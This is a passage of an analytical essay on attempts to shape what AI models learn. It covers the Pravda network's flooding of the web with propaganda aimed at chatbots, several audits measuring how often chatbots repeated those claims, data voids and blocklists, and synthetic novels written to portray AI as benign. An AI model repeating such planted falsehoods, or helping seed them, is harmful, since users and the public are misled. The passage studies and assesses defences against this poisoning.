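Anyone can use these routes to spread falsehoods. The best-known case is the Pravda network, whose name is Russian for "truth". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 sites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at people. Its researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming"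 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories, which the chatbots debunked in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict on in 18.2%. NewsGuard says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

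Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less repetition. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers in total. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 of those citations came in reply to the ten narrow prompts, five from NewsGuard's audit and five about obscure details that only Pravda sites had covered. The other three prompts, about famous, widely debunked claims, produced none.

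They conclude that the cause is data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable text. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The last criticism seems inconsistent with the separate figure for debunked answers. The complaint about obscure prompts is stronger, because most people never ask such things.

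But data voids and grooming can easily occur together, since a competent propagandist would choose subjects that nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and *AI and Data Voids* (2025), by NewsGuard's Sadeghi, is about gaps in online information. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a void deliberately. Their study is good evidence that ordinary users seldom see this material, but weak evidence about what the network's owners intend.

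Neither audit can show what the models learned in training, because the chatbots could search the web. Miller's *AI Manipulation* distinguishes between planting pages for a chatbot's search tool to find and attacking its training data. Miller also co-wrote a 2026 report for Demos, a British think tank, on how five models handled claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

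GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested data voids by asking models about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but often with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to saying it had found no evidence.

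| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that supported or repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 10 narrow claims and 3 famous ones | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 20% and 34% (presented as true) |

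The audits used different questions, models and definitions, so these figures don't form a trend. Newer chatbots can do well on recent falsehoods. NPR tested chatbots with 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and reported in its headline that they did "surprisingly well" (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

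The network could still affect training, because planted documents would be almost the only text about a village that newspapers never mention. Only a test with search switched off could show whether it does.

Propagandists are happy to let anyone copy their work, which is a problem for an open collection. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that sites' terms of service now restrict 45% of the text in C4, with good sources disproportionately affected. A rule that accepts only freely licensed text will therefore exclude many careful newspapers, but it would accept a Pravda site that added a one-line free license to its pages.

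Russian influence efforts also target trusted collections. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents, describes a sanctioned Russian agency's plans to build imitations of Wikipedia. For Germany, the agency planned about 200,000 web pages, with at least 100 edits a month to sway search results and "train" six AI platforms. The documents don't show that any model learned from this material.

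A blocklist may do little to stop a model from agreeing with false claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the sites appeared in the search results for 1 of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, but the sample is too small to show whether the blocklist helps.

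Alyukov and colleagues would rather fill the gaps, and they suggest that search companies work with news organisations to do so before propagandists do. But news organisations rarely publish articles saying that Russia has not captured a particular village. A dated public record of who controls each village would provide that information without repeating the rumour, and volunteers could maintain one.

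### Five thousand novels about friendly AI

Aaron Silverbook also tries to influence models through volume, but he does it openly. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guesses that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. That leaves about 300 million words in which the AI behaves well. He calculates that he could double that number for about $7,000, because a model can write a 100,000-word novel for a few dollars.

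Scott Alexander's grant programme gave him $5,000. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes the announcement, in which Alexander recalls that he had proposed something similar himself and thought he was joking.

Silverbook's first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, announced 5,000 novels. Most retell existing plots, because models wrote shapeless stories when they invented their own. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". At 100,000 words each, the novels would total 500 million words, more than his estimate of all existing fiction about good AI. His starting figures were guesses, though, and the novels would still be a tiny part of a training corpus.

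Silverbook then tried to avoid the existing stories about AI altogether. *Special Persona Training* describes how his team generated 40,000 short stories about invented angelic beings who always help humanity. They planned to train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. Geodesic Research ran the experiment and found mildly positive results, but dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories. Silverbook is now more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape a model's character. He also worries that telling a deployed model it is an angel would confuse it, since that is false.

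The project differs from the Pravda network because Silverbook put his name to it, published the texts as a labelled dataset and said what he hoped they would do. Developers can therefore use or exclude the texts knowingly. They would not have had that choice if he had spread the same novels over thousands of anonymous sites, even though the novels portray robots as kind.

### Imposing one's values

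Alexander's broader worry about trying to influence AI applies even to honest writers. On Astral Codex Ten, he separates a liberal society's "substructure", such as freedom, fairness and education, from the "superstructure" of personal values that people build on it for themselves. He argues that an AI that cares what people think must already have the substructure, so it hardly needs his essays to acquire it. He thinks the superstructure values, by definition, shouldn't be imposed on others.

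As a possible solution, he considers an AI that settles some moral questions by consulting all humans, living and dead, which would make writing a kind of vote. But he doubts there are enough such questions to justify a whole writing career when a short list of moral opinions would do. He also asks how much influence he wants over his descendants' lives after his death, and whether he should be able to stop them from writing bad poetry.

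The usual reply, which fits Gwern's case for publishing, is that if a writer stays silent, a model will learn its values from other people's text. Some of those people publish 3.6 million articles a year. The reply seems right, if incomplete, because a model has to learn about human disagreements from somebody, and it will learn about them badly if only the loudest people write.

The reply justifies contributing one's own opinion, but not multiplying it. When the woman writes that she wants cars out of the town centre, a model can learn that one resident thinks so. If she generates 10,000 versions under invented names, it may learn that the whole town does. A collection could attribute every opinion to a real contributor and limit how much each person can submit. The limit would bring $r$, the relative amount that each side writes, closer to 1, but it would not add the views of people who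 never contribute.

Editors would still have influence. Alexander once spent half an hour trying to dissuade a man who planned to train AI on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics. The man was going to do it anyway, but he offered to let Alexander recommend some books, and Alexander couldn't name one. A collection of facts and attributed accounts doesn't require anyone to pick the great books, but its editors must still decide which claims count as disputed, and people on the losing side will have a fair complaint.
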